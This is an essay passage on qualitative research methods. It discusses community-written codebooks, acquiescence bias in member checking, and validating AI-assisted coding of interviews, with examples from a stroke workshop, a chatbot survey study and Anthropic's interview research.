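The stroke workshop provides some evidence for letting a community write the codebook. Before the patients arrived, groups of experienced professionals with medical notes in front of them broke each activity into steps and wrote phrases like "absence of force in flexor/extensors". After the patients joined, the discussion turned to things the professionals had left out, including fear of falling, water that felt like fire, and a splint that would match an outfit. The comparison has no control group, and the worksheet's separate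 space for the patient's experience would have prompted some of the change. It is still direct evidence that outsiders and the people concerned start with different headings.

Even a community's own codebook would leave borderline cases undecided, as the definitions of "modesty" did. Researchers would still need members to judge these cases, and would have to decide which members to ask.

Member checking lets people correct a reading of what they said, but they may be too polite to do so. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) assigned 1,800 survey participants to chatbots that asked for more detail and coded the answers during the conversation. The chatbots coded moderately well but applied slightly too many codes, which Sepulvado attributes to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever is suggested to them. The stroke survivors all gave the workshop the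 highest possible mark for capturing their needs, but Beck and colleagues suspect that unequal power between the survivors and the clinicians who accompanied them contributed to the ratings.

Researchers could measure this tendency by occasionally showing participants a code from someone else's interview. If 90% of parents accepted the model's code for their own interview and 80% accepted one from a stranger's, the 90% would be little evidence of the model's accuracy. General themes are especially easy to accept. In the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant in Anthropic's study reports finding many of the study's common themes in their own transcript. But themes such as fear of losing control would fit many people, so the match is weak evidence that Claude coded that interview correctly.

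The participant could make the comparison only because they had saved a copy of the conversation, which was no longer in their chat history. Researchers who want people to correct a model's reading would need to give them the transcript and the codes attached to it.
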